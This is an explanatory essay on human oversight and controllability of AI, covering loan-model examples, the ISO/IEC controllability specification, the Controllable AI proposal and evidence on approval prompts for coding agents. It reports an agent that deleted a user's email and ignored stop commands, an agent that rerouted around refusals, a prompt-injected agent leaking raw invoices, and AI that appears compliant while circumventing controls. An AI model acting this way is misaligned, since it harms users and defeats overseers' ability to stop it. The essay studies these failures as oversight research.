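# Human-in-the-loop design and controllable AI: detecting malfunctions and recovering from dangerous situations

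## What it means for a person to be in the loop and for a system to be controllable

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that it cannot complete some or all of its decisions without a person's active participation. Controllable AI is a design approach, dating from 2023, that assumes any AI system may fail and therefore requires ways to detect the failure and regain control. Neither requires the other, since a person can take part in every decision of a system that nobody can control, and a system can be under control without anyone taking part in its decisions. The two still often appear together. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the European Union's AI Act, discusses controllable AI under the heading of human-in-the-loop design, as a reason to keep people able to detect malfunctions and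 recover from dangerous situations.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" also often refers to people who label training examples, and in simulation to a real pilot or driver at the controls of a simulated vehicle. The sense relevant to control concerns a system already in operation whose outputs affect someone.

### A loan desk with and without a person

A bank might use a model to handle applications for personal loans. The model reads the application and the credit history, estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and approves or refuses the loan.

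A loan officer who must sign every decision before it takes effect is in the loop. While she is away, applications pile up and no loans are paid out. She can prevent any approval or refusal that she recognises as wrong.

Suppose the bank stops requiring the officer's signature. The model approves loans by itself, and each loan pays out after an hour unless the officer, who is watching on a screen, blocks the payment. She is now on the loop. Loans pay out even while she is at lunch. She can prevent only the mistakes she spots within the hour, and if several hundred applications come in that day, she will not look at most of them.

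If the bank also removes the screen and the button, no person is in the loop or on it. The bank may learn from missed repayments, months later, that the model was approving bad loans, but nobody was in a position to prevent them.

Loans are now routinely made without an employee signing off on each one. Upstart, an American company whose models are used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, describes more than 90% of its loans as fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives the figure as 91% for the third quarter of 2025. This percentage doesn't show whether staff monitor the flow of approvals and could halt it.

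The lunch test is a rough version of Baum and Laux's causal definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). On their account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

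A loan officer who signs everything unread is still in the loop, because decisions still need her approval. Baum and Laux accept this consequence of their definition, which describes a person's position but doesn't guarantee what she does in it. They hold that oversight requires preparation for the job and a real ability to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it, and the loan example makes this plausible.

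The timing of an intervention also matters. An officer who reviews last week's loans on Monday cannot stop any of them, but she can have the model adjusted before the next batch. A manager who caps automatic loans at $10,000 and revisits the cap every quarter doesn't change individual decisions either, but the cap prevents the model from approving a $50,000 loan by mistake. Baum and Laux count both as people on the loop, but note that only someone who can act before a decision takes effect can change that decision. The length of the delay doesn't matter as long as the person acts before then. If the model approves loans overnight and they pay out at nine unless somebody blocks them, an officer who arrives at eight can still stop them.

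One person can also hold several of these positions at once. For example, a loan officer might have to sign every loan above $10,000 but only monitor the smaller ones. A bank that claims to have "a human in the loop" therefore says very little unless it specifies which decisions it means.

Not everybody uses the words this way. They have a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those whose operator can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop). Human Rights Watch also put some on-the-loop weapons into the last group because the supervision was so limited. One system that raised this worry was the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator is on the loop by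 definition but can prevent almost nothing. According to the military analyst Peter Singer, whom the report quotes, the operator has half a second to overrule the machine, and few operators are willing to try.

*Human Agency and Oversight* repeats a looser definition from the European Union's expert group on AI, which says a person is in the loop if they can intervene in every decision cycle. The group considered this often neither possible nor desirable. The officer with the blocking button might count as in the loop under this definition, because she could intervene in each loan. Baum and Laux's definition puts her on the loop instead, since the system does not require her to intervene. Their definition is better for checking a claim, because the check is to find out what the system does when nobody responds.

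### Degrees of automation

There are many arrangements between an officer doing all the work and a model doing all of it, and engineers have ranked them for almost half a century. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and gave rise to a scale of ten levels. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At higher levels the computer acts first and is less and less obliged to inform the person afterwards, until at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

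The loan desk with a signature sits at level 5 and the desk with the one-hour delay at level 6. Baum and Laux object that numbering these as consecutive steps hides a change in kind in the person's role, from approving each decision to being able to stop it. They are right, and this is a practical concern. In software, the difference may be a single setting that determines what the program does when the time for an answer runs out, so a bank could move from level 5 to level 6 without changing the model, the screen or the officer.

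Newer scales follow the same pattern, including the car industry's levels of driving automation and recent levels for AI agents. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues name each level after the role left to the user. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises them, an operator directs every action; a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent; a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads; an approver approves actions in specified risky situations; an observer only monitors. The user's means of control shrink as the agent's autonomy grows. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any point. An approver can set conditions in advance for when the agent has to ask. An observer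 has only activity logs and an emergency off switch.

An autonomy level measures how much a system does by itself, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone could see trouble coming and stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with deployed agents into 12 kinds of failure, and every kind occurred at both autonomy levels the study distinguishes. What users could know, see, stop and undo depended on the configuration in which the agent ran as well as on the model. Lowering the autonomy level changes the form a failure takes and how far it reaches, but it does not give users a way to stop the system if they lack one.

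### Controllability and its two conditions

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) published the technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200) in April 2024. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller, meaning an authorised human or other external agent, intervene in the system's functioning.

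To be controllable, a system must represent its state to the controller well enough to be controlled. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose the bank's feed of credit histories freezes and the model keeps scoring applicants with old data, but the officer's screen shows a green light because the server is still running. The pause button works, but she has no reason to press it. Or suppose the screen shows that the feed has frozen, but the pause command joins a queue behind forty thousand waiting applications. She then knows what is wrong but can't stop the model until it has processed those applications.

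A controller acts on a system through control points, the parts of its interface where someone can apply control, such as a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. A given purpose usually needs only some of them, and ISO/IEC call that subset the span of control. The officer might be able to block one loan, while a risk manager could change the approval threshold and an engineer could shut the model down. ISO/IEC also allow ordinary functions to serve as control points, even if they weren't built for control. For example, a bank whose model had no pause button could get much the same effect by setting the maximum loan to zero.

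"State" is a technical term here for a stage or phase of a system's operation, which shows in its internal parameters and observable characteristics. The loan model might have one state for normal scoring, one for scoring with incomplete data and one for a pause in which every application goes to staff. ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, can be observed through logs or similar means, and can be entered through defined operations. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully determine in advance what a deep-learning model will output. Such a system may therefore always have states that its designers never identified and that have no indicator on the screen.

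### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state about which there is uncertainty. A controller who cannot tell whether the loan model is working from current data therefore has to treat its state as unsafe until someone finds out.

Safety in this sense is separate from working properly. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system, much like the one above, that wrongly predicts an applicant will not repay and blocks a loan that should have gone through. The system has failed to operate as specified, but ISO/IEC do not take this failure to mean that it has entered an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while operating as specified. If the bank specified a model that approves anyone with a steady income, regardless of existing debts, the model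 could follow its specification exactly and lead thousands of people into debts they cannot pay.

The credit example is open to dispute because the definition does not settle whose wants count. A refusal on false grounds is surely an unwanted consequence for the applicant, who may lose a house over it. Still, it is useful to distinguish malfunction from harm. A malfunction is behaviour that departs too far from what the designers intended, whether or not harm follows. Monitors need to look for both, because a system can do harm while working exactly as designed, and many malfunctions can be caught before they cause harm, while they are still easy to fix.

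The worst case is the out-of-control state, which ISO/IEC define as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. The causes they list include broken communication, defects, lack of resources and security problems.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. In February 2026, it acted without asking. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but lost the instruction in her real inbox and deleted everything. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, but adds that the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue said the instruction was lost during context compaction, when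 the software condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited working memory. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the process there.

Yue could no longer control the agent through the chat window, though the machine it ran on still responded. She had never been in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, although she had good reason to think she was. The requirement for her approval was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. The software did not block deletions she hadn't approved, and they began once that sentence was gone.

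### Control without a person, and a person without control

ISO/IEC deliberately leave open who or what the controller is. A diagram in their specification shows a human figure operating an AI system, but they note beneath it that the figure is not necessarily a human. They treat a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. For example, the bank could write a small program that compares each hour's approval rate with last month's average and switches the model off if the gap grows too wide. The model would then be controllable even when nobody is in the building.

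The opposite case, in which a person is in the loop of a system she cannot control, is probably the more common problem. For example, a loan officer may have to sign every loan but see only a name, an amount and the word "approve". She cannot see the data behind the recommendation, pause the model or change its threshold. Withholding her signature gives her control over that one loan, but it does not change the model, and the next bad recommendation will look just like the good ones.

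ISO and IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which seems right. However, a buyer who has a vendor's assurance that a product is controllable still does not know whether anyone will be able to intervene.

The steps in controlling a running system are, in rough order, to permit or refer, detect, hand over, stop, restore and correct. On the Tuesday when the credit feed freezes, the large loans wait for the officer's permission and the model refers the applications it cannot score to her, which prevents part of the damage. To limit the rest, a person or program has to detect that approvals have jumped, and control has to pass to someone who understands what the jump means and can stop the automatic approvals. The bank then restores what it can by recovering money from loans it should not have made and reopening the service. Its engineers correct the system so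 that the next frozen feed sets off an alarm. The order can vary, as when the three-in-the-morning program stops the model first and hands the problem to a person when the office opens.

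## Controllable AI as an alternative to trustworthy AI

Governments and standards bodies usually describe the AI they want as trustworthy. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published seven characteristics of it. Both lists describe a system that deserves people's trust because it is, among other things, safe, fair, secure and open to inspection. *Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that developers regard no AI system as trustworthy, and build in ways to detect malfunctions and regain control.

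Under the controllable AI proposal, people can regain control by correcting the fault or removing the AI component. If the credit feed freezes at a bank's loan desk, the bank could repair the feed and score the applications again, or switch the model off and have staff read them.

The assumption has a precedent in computer security. A "zero trust" network checks every request, even one from inside the company's building. *Never trust, always verify* (2022) applied this rule to AI a year earlier, but still aimed to identify the properties that would make an AI system trustworthy. Kieseberg and colleagues abandoned that goal for many real systems.

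AI models are hard to inspect and test. A deep-learning model can have billions of parameters, and what it has learned is spread across many layers, so tracing how it reached a result is extremely difficult. Tiny changes to an input can produce a completely different output. Some models also keep learning while in use, so a system tested today may behave differently tomorrow. Testing can even damage these models, because security testers often feed a program random data to see whether it breaks, and a model that learns from its inputs may learn from that data.

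They also think developers focus too much on code and too little on data. A bank could review every line of its loan software and miss a fault that came from the training data.

### What the proposal weakens and what it drops

Both lists come with a warning that their items may conflict with each other or with a particular use, in which case developers have to compromise. Kieseberg and colleagues weaken some items even where there is no conflict. The table compares their proposal with both lists.

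| EU expert group | Nearest NIST characteristic | Controllable AI (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Calls the emphasis on it problematic in some automated settings |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Assumes failure; keeps security in principle, with exceptions for overrides and emergency backdoors |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Keeps privacy as far as the use allows; asks for better records of data |
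| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Demotes explainability from a requirement to one method among several; weakens transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | No separate treatment; allows deliberate bias as a technique |
| Environmental and societal well-being | None | Drops it |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | No separate treatment |

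In the entry on transparency, Kieseberg and colleagues weaken the requirement because people can't meet it either, since they forget things and decide by intuition. A few pages later, they say that an operator must be able to tell which decisions the AI made in order to detect and manage a loss of control, and they want a record of the data the system was using at the time. These positions are in tension unless "transparency" covers two separate things, explaining a decision and recording it. The bank can do without knowing why the model refused an applicant, but it must know that the model refused her, when, and on what data. Without those records, the bank could not list the loans to review after the feed froze.

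Other researchers treat transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness, according to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society.

Controllable AI departs less from trustworthy AI on security. A fully hardened system could lock out the people who need to stop it, so Kieseberg and colleagues would allow a deliberate way in. They acknowledge that most security researchers would call this a weakness.

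Dropping societal well-being has larger consequences. Kieseberg and colleagues argue that well-being depends on how a system is used and on one's ideology, that it is highly debatable for military systems, and that it fits badly with an approach focused on control. They may be right, but a monitor that compares a system with its specification will not detect a problem when the specification itself is harmful.

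*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Controllable AI is almost entirely about achieving goals. It helps whoever has set the goal, so a bank that adopts it still needs another way to decide whether the goal is acceptable.

Their definition also complicates the idea that people regain control by removing the AI component. They point out that people can lose control of what they care about through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. For example, a hospital that switches off a faulty triage model but has nobody to sort the patients loses control of its emergency room, even though it still controls the model.

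### The comparison with human decisions

The main philosophical argument for the proposal is that people cannot explain many of their own decisions. A driver who hits a car she overlooked often cannot say why she overlooked it. Kieseberg and colleagues find it odd that we license such drivers but require self-driving cars to be fully explainable.

Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger restated the proposal and developed the argument for it in 2024 in *ERCIM News*, a European computing research magazine. They write that we typically check whether a person's decisions are more or less correct and, if they aren't, make sure that someone corrects the decisions or that the person faces consequences. They want to treat AI the same way.

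*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which is based on a system's observable reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which is based on its external behaviour. Our trust in other drivers is almost entirely extrinsic, because we know that they passed a test and that most drivers get home safely.

The argument shows that we can sensibly rely on a decision-maker who can't explain herself. It is weaker as a reason to stop asking for explanations, because people and models differ in relevant ways. A driver's blind spot affects only her own driving, whereas a flaw in a driving model is present in every car that runs it. We also know from long experience that people get tired, drunk and distracted, and we can look for the signs, but a model may fail on an image that no human would find difficult. Finally, the threat of losing her licence makes a driver more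 careful, but we can't count on the prospect of a shutdown to do the same for a model.

Some jobs do require people to give reasons for their decisions. We expect a judge to explain a sentence, even though the explanation may not capture everything that influenced her, because the defendant needs something to appeal against. If we hold AI to the standards we apply to people, an AI that does a judge's work should also have to explain its decisions, even if an AI that drives a car does not.

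The 2024 article adds a comparison with digestion. Scientists do not fully understand the human digestive system, but anybody can tell when something has gone badly wrong with it. The comparison shows that people can detect a malfunction without being able to explain it. It also shows the limits of such detection, because some of the worst malfunctions have no obvious signs. Bowel cancer, for example, can grow for years without symptoms, which is why health services screen people who feel fine.

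### Ten points of accuracy

Kieseberg and colleagues say they would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer detection system to make it explainable. Suppose an opaque model finds 900 of every 1,000 cancers and an explainable one finds 800. Choosing the explainable model means missing another 100 cancers. To make up the difference, doctors working with it would have to find half of the 200 cancers it missed, which seems a lot to ask.

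They are right if that is the choice, but the ten-point gap is an illustration, and they name no pair of cancer detection systems that differ by that much. A hospital might well choose an explainable system that performed only half a point worse.

Explanations can also sometimes protect accuracy, although they are supposed to reduce it. The figure of 900 comes from a test, and it holds in the clinic only if the clinic resembles the test. Suppose most of the cancer images used in training came from one specialist hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner, and the model learned to look for the mark. It would do very well on test images from the same hospitals and badly everywhere else. An explanation that highlighted the corner of the image could expose the mistake before anyone used the model. Without one, doctors might find out only when the missed cancers had grown.

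This does not require an explanation for every patient. Developers could study the model's reasoning before release and then run the model as an opaque system. That would fit the proposal, which keeps explainability as a method. Kieseberg and colleagues call it one of the most powerful methods for detecting a loss of control, where it is available.

Their other practical argument is commercial. They describe a gold-digger mindset around AI and expect that developers will not choose explainable systems if they are less powerful, because regulations are vague and companies and nations are competing.

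This forecast seems sound, but it doesn't follow that regulators should give way. Competition discourages compliance with most safety rules, and the usual answer is to apply the rule to all the competitors. The same pressure also threatens Controllable AI, because a monitor, a fallback and people who know how to use them cost money every month, yet appear to do nothing when there are no malfunctions. The proposal's advantage is that a monitor can leave the main model's accuracy unchanged, so a company that would refuse to ship a weaker product might still pay for a second program to watch the model.

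### Failure as a starting assumption

The 2024 article reduces the approach to two requirements:

1. The operator needs controls that detect when an AI system deviates too much from its target or typical behaviour.
2. The operator needs methods to recalibrate the system or shut it down on detecting such misbehaviour.

Neither requirement calls for explanations, because the operator has to recognise when a conclusion is too far off but does not need to know how the system reached it.

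"Target or typical" combines two standards that can conflict. If a loan model has always treated one neighbourhood unfairly, doing so again is typical behaviour, though it is far from the target. A jump in approvals the week after a pay rise at the town's largest employer is untypical but may be entirely correct. A monitor that checks only whether behaviour is typical will miss the first case and raise a false alarm about the second. Measuring the distance from the target is better, but somebody then has to specify the target in a form that a monitor can check, which is the hard part for many tasks.

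Kieseberg and colleagues also insist in the 2024 article that designers assume failure from the beginning. They call Controllable AI a design philosophy, like privacy by design, rather than a set of techniques that a developer can add to a finished product. They leave this claim mostly undefended, but the loan desk example shows why it is plausible. Suppose the bank installs its model, lets its loan officers go and decides two years later that it needs a way to work without the model. It can add an off switch in an afternoon, but by then nobody remembers how to assess an application by hand, and the new software may no longer collect the documents a person would need. If the bank had planned for failure at the start, it would have kept a few officers in practice and the documents on file.

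The article's techniques include non-AI alternatives, simple checks on results, surveys of the training data and rules that block harmful decisions. Some of these are easy to add late. For example, a check that rejects loans above a certain size needs little more than access to the output. The claim is therefore too strong for detection in general but about right for the fallback.

### From automatic checks to a person in the loop

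The original proposal gives people a fairly small role. Comparing the two lists, Kieseberg and colleagues say that the EU group's greater focus on human oversight can be problematic in industrial automation, in health technology that runs in the background of daily life, and in clinical applications. They don't explain why, but speed is one likely reason, since a person can't approve each movement of a robot arm. They also describe whoever steers a model's continued learning, human or machine, as an additional liability, because that person or program influences what the system becomes.

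Most of the proposed techniques do not need a person. One program detects an impossible result, and another overrides the decision or shuts the system down.

Calvano and colleagues cite the same 2023 paper in support of human-in-the-loop design, but they hold that people can take control properly only if the model is suitably transparent and the interface gives plenty of feedback and makes clear what the user can do. They thus restore emphasis on the person and on transparency, both of which the 2023 paper had played down.

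Their version is a reasonable proposal, because a person needs information to detect malfunctions, but it differs from the 2023 paper's.

The phrase has since acquired further meanings. *Position* (2026) defines a "Controllable AI System" as one that higher-priority control signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect while it runs, and that works normally when no such signal is active. This definition focuses on obedience to commands and does not imply a general distrust of AI. The system is meant to complement alignment, the effort to give AI the right aims. It is a design target that nobody has yet fully built.

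Loose vocabulary is common in this field. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requirements for human oversight could put vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into practice. They note that the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the OECD's AI principles all use such terms.

### Meaningful human control

The older idea of "meaningful human control" came from the worry that a machine might kill someone and nobody would be answerable for the death. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

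The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a theoretical basis in 2018, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons, especially strong ones, and is her own. A driver who would stop if he saw a child in the road is acting through a process that responds to reasons. If someone had secretly drugged him, the process would not be his own.

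Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over a system made up of people and machines. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

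Neither condition requires a person to be ready to intervene while the system operates. An airbag, for example, inflates too quickly for anyone to intervene. It arguably meets both conditions, because it does what its designers had good reason to want in a crash, and there are engineers who understand it and can answer for it. But it would fail most tests of controllability, since no driver can stop it once it is triggered.

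A system can also meet both requirements of the 2024 article and still fail the tracing condition. Suppose the bank buys its loan model from one vendor and an automatic monitor from another, and the monitor reliably shuts the model down when approvals go wrong. If nobody at the bank understands either product or accepts responsibility for what they do, the bank fails the tracing condition. Controllable AI would limit the damage to borrowers in this case, but they would not know whom to blame.

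The two approaches also disagree about explanations. Liu and Xu hold that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how the AI decides, so interpretability is the basis of meaningful human control. This is too strong as a general claim, because a passenger who can see that a train is about to hit something can pull the emergency brake without knowing anything about the signalling software. Understanding matters more when the harm is hard to see or the right response is subtler than stopping.

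Liu and Xu report broad agreement with the ideal of meaningful human control but no universally accepted definition, and they mention American criticism that the term is too subjective to apply. The 2024 requirements are narrower and easier to test. For example, a tester can feed a system bad data and time how long it takes to stop.

### Who checks the monitor?

If no AI system deserves trust, then neither does an AI system that monitors another one. Adding another AI to check the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because that AI wouldn't deserve trust either.

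The available reply is to make the monitor much simpler than the model, and it is a good one. The 2024 article suggests checks based on human knowledge or on far simpler, explainable models. For example, a rule that nobody may borrow more than ten times their income takes one line of code, and anyone can see whether it is right. The approach still depends on explainability, because it gives up explaining the main model but relies on people understanding the monitor.

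Controllable AI works as long as simple checks can recognise the failures that matter. Harder failures need a more complex monitor, which may make the same mistakes as the model. If a model errs in one case out of 100 and a monitor catches nine errors out of ten, one case in 1,000 is an undetected error, provided the monitor's misses are unrelated to what made the model err. But the monitor's detection rate may have been measured on easy errors. If the two programs learned from similar data and fail on the same kinds of cases, the true figure could be close to one in 100. The 2023 paper faces this difficulty when it proposes checking the first model with a second, trained on data that is different from the original but more or less redundant to it.

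A human monitor can also misunderstand what the AI is doing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, lists cases in which the controller has the means to act but uses them wrongly because she is mistaken about the AI. In one, the AI appears compliant while acting independently of the control. In another, it understands the control system better than the controller does and circumvents it. Kieseberg and colleagues write mainly about systems that break or that attackers corrupt. A system that behaves well because it is being watched would be harder for their approach to handle, since the system would be shaping the evidence the monitor relies on.

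Other errors escape detection because each decision looks fine by itself. A bank might refuse a loan to a woman with a modest income and a short credit history. That could be a sound decision, or the model could be penalising her for her postcode. A limit on loan sizes would not reveal which. The 2024 article proposes surveying the training data for bias, which avoids having to examine the internal workings of a complex model. The bank could also compare refusal rates between groups of similar applicants. Both methods may well show that the model is biased overall, but neither would show whether the bias decided this applicant's case. For that, she needs some account of why the model refused her.

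The 2023 paper is a 12-page editorial meant to start a discussion, and it reports no experiments. It calls for extensive experiments and case studies, and for standard ways to assess and certify controllability. Some parts of the approach are much older than the proposal. For example, factories already check for impossible sensor readings. But the editorial doesn't test whether the parts work better together as a design philosophy.

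In January 2026 the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, where Kieseberg works, started a project with the security company XSEC to put controllable AI into practice. USTP's *AISEC*, the university's description of the project, acknowledges that there is no easy-to-use toolkit for making modern AI systems controllable. FFG's *AISEC* (2026), the Austrian funding agency's record, puts the grant at €288,946 and estimates that marketable products could follow in three to five years. The researchers plan to look for signs that someone has attacked or compromised an AI system and use those signs to trigger controls. They will also study whether the controls have side effects, such as making a system depart from its normal behaviour when nothing is wrong.

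## Approval by a person before the system acts

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or a checking program permits it. The loan officer's signature is one. Most of the recent evidence about approval comes from AI agents, because they request it so often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 had users approve individual actions while the agent worked. One of these products, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A single request to it, such as reorganising the login code, can produce dozens of approval prompts.

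### The steps of an approval gate

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to clean up old branches. Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some exist only on her computer, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those that look old and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log.

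The gate's software has to hold each command until a person approves it. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because the agent can lose that instruction. Summer Yue's agent did, and it began acting on her inbox without asking.

The software then sorts the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which rules that forbid actions come first, then rules that permit routine ones, and a person decides whatever is left. The sorting depends on whether anyone could undo the action and how much damage it could do. A single rule for all deletions would not account for these differences. Deleting a branch on the programmer's own computer affects only her, and she can often get it back, but deleting one on the server could destroy a colleague's only copy of a month's work.

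If the action reaches the programmer, she sees a prompt and can usually allow the action once, allow all similar actions from now on, or refuse. Allowing all similar actions is a much bigger decision than it looks in the middle of a task, because the system will no longer ask her before running any command that the permission covers.

After a reviewer approves an action, the software must run exactly what she approved. Otherwise, an agent could get permission to delete two branches and then delete twenty. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed a gate that ties each approval to a particular tool, file and recipient, and checks again if any of them changes after the review.

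Finally, the software records what the agent proposed, what the programmer decided and what happened. Hossain and colleagues take this record from the actual commands and their effects, never from the agent's own account. If a teammate's branch is missing, the team can check whether someone approved the deletion.

When a person refuses an agent's request, the agent still has the same goal but one fewer way to reach it. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still within the boundary.

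### What the reviewer sees

An approval prompt can show the exact command without showing what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, and the prompt would be the same in any project. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another, where a configuration file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its entire history.

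*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script.

Wu and colleagues propose running a command before anyone approves it. Their system takes a snapshot of an isolated working environment, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which outside addresses it tried to contact. A separate language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. The system keeps the result if the model allows the command and returns to the snapshot if the model blocks it.

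They tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool would delete or overwrite a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. The new system wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A model gave the approval in these tests, but a person could read the same report. The method suits commands whose effects stay on one machine. It can't be used to rehearse sending an email to a customer, because restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend the email.

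A request for approval can be dangerous because of what happened in earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a vendor's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

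In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt used the same facts as the log but stated the consequence directly, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This last improvement may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

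Better information also takes longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the best version. Over 50 prompts, that adds about 14 minutes. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. More informative prompts are probably practical only if approval requests are rare.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve request after request tend to stop reading them, a tendency known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

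A high approval rate does not by itself show whether reviewers are reading the commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether reviewers are reading, someone has to show them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated classifier, a program that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

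The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The findings warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they might have read less carefully than a programmer whose company's database was at stake.

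Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of forbidden requests even with the conventional prompt. But half of the requests they saw were forbidden, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, which is closer to ordinary work. I expect the true rate for attentive users to be well above 13.6%, but the fall over a session is hard to dismiss.

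Many users bypass the approval step themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Automatic approval was part of the problem in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work.

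Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, quoted in Anthropic's customer profiles *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), describes returning to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If other users do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because the work is more dangerous.

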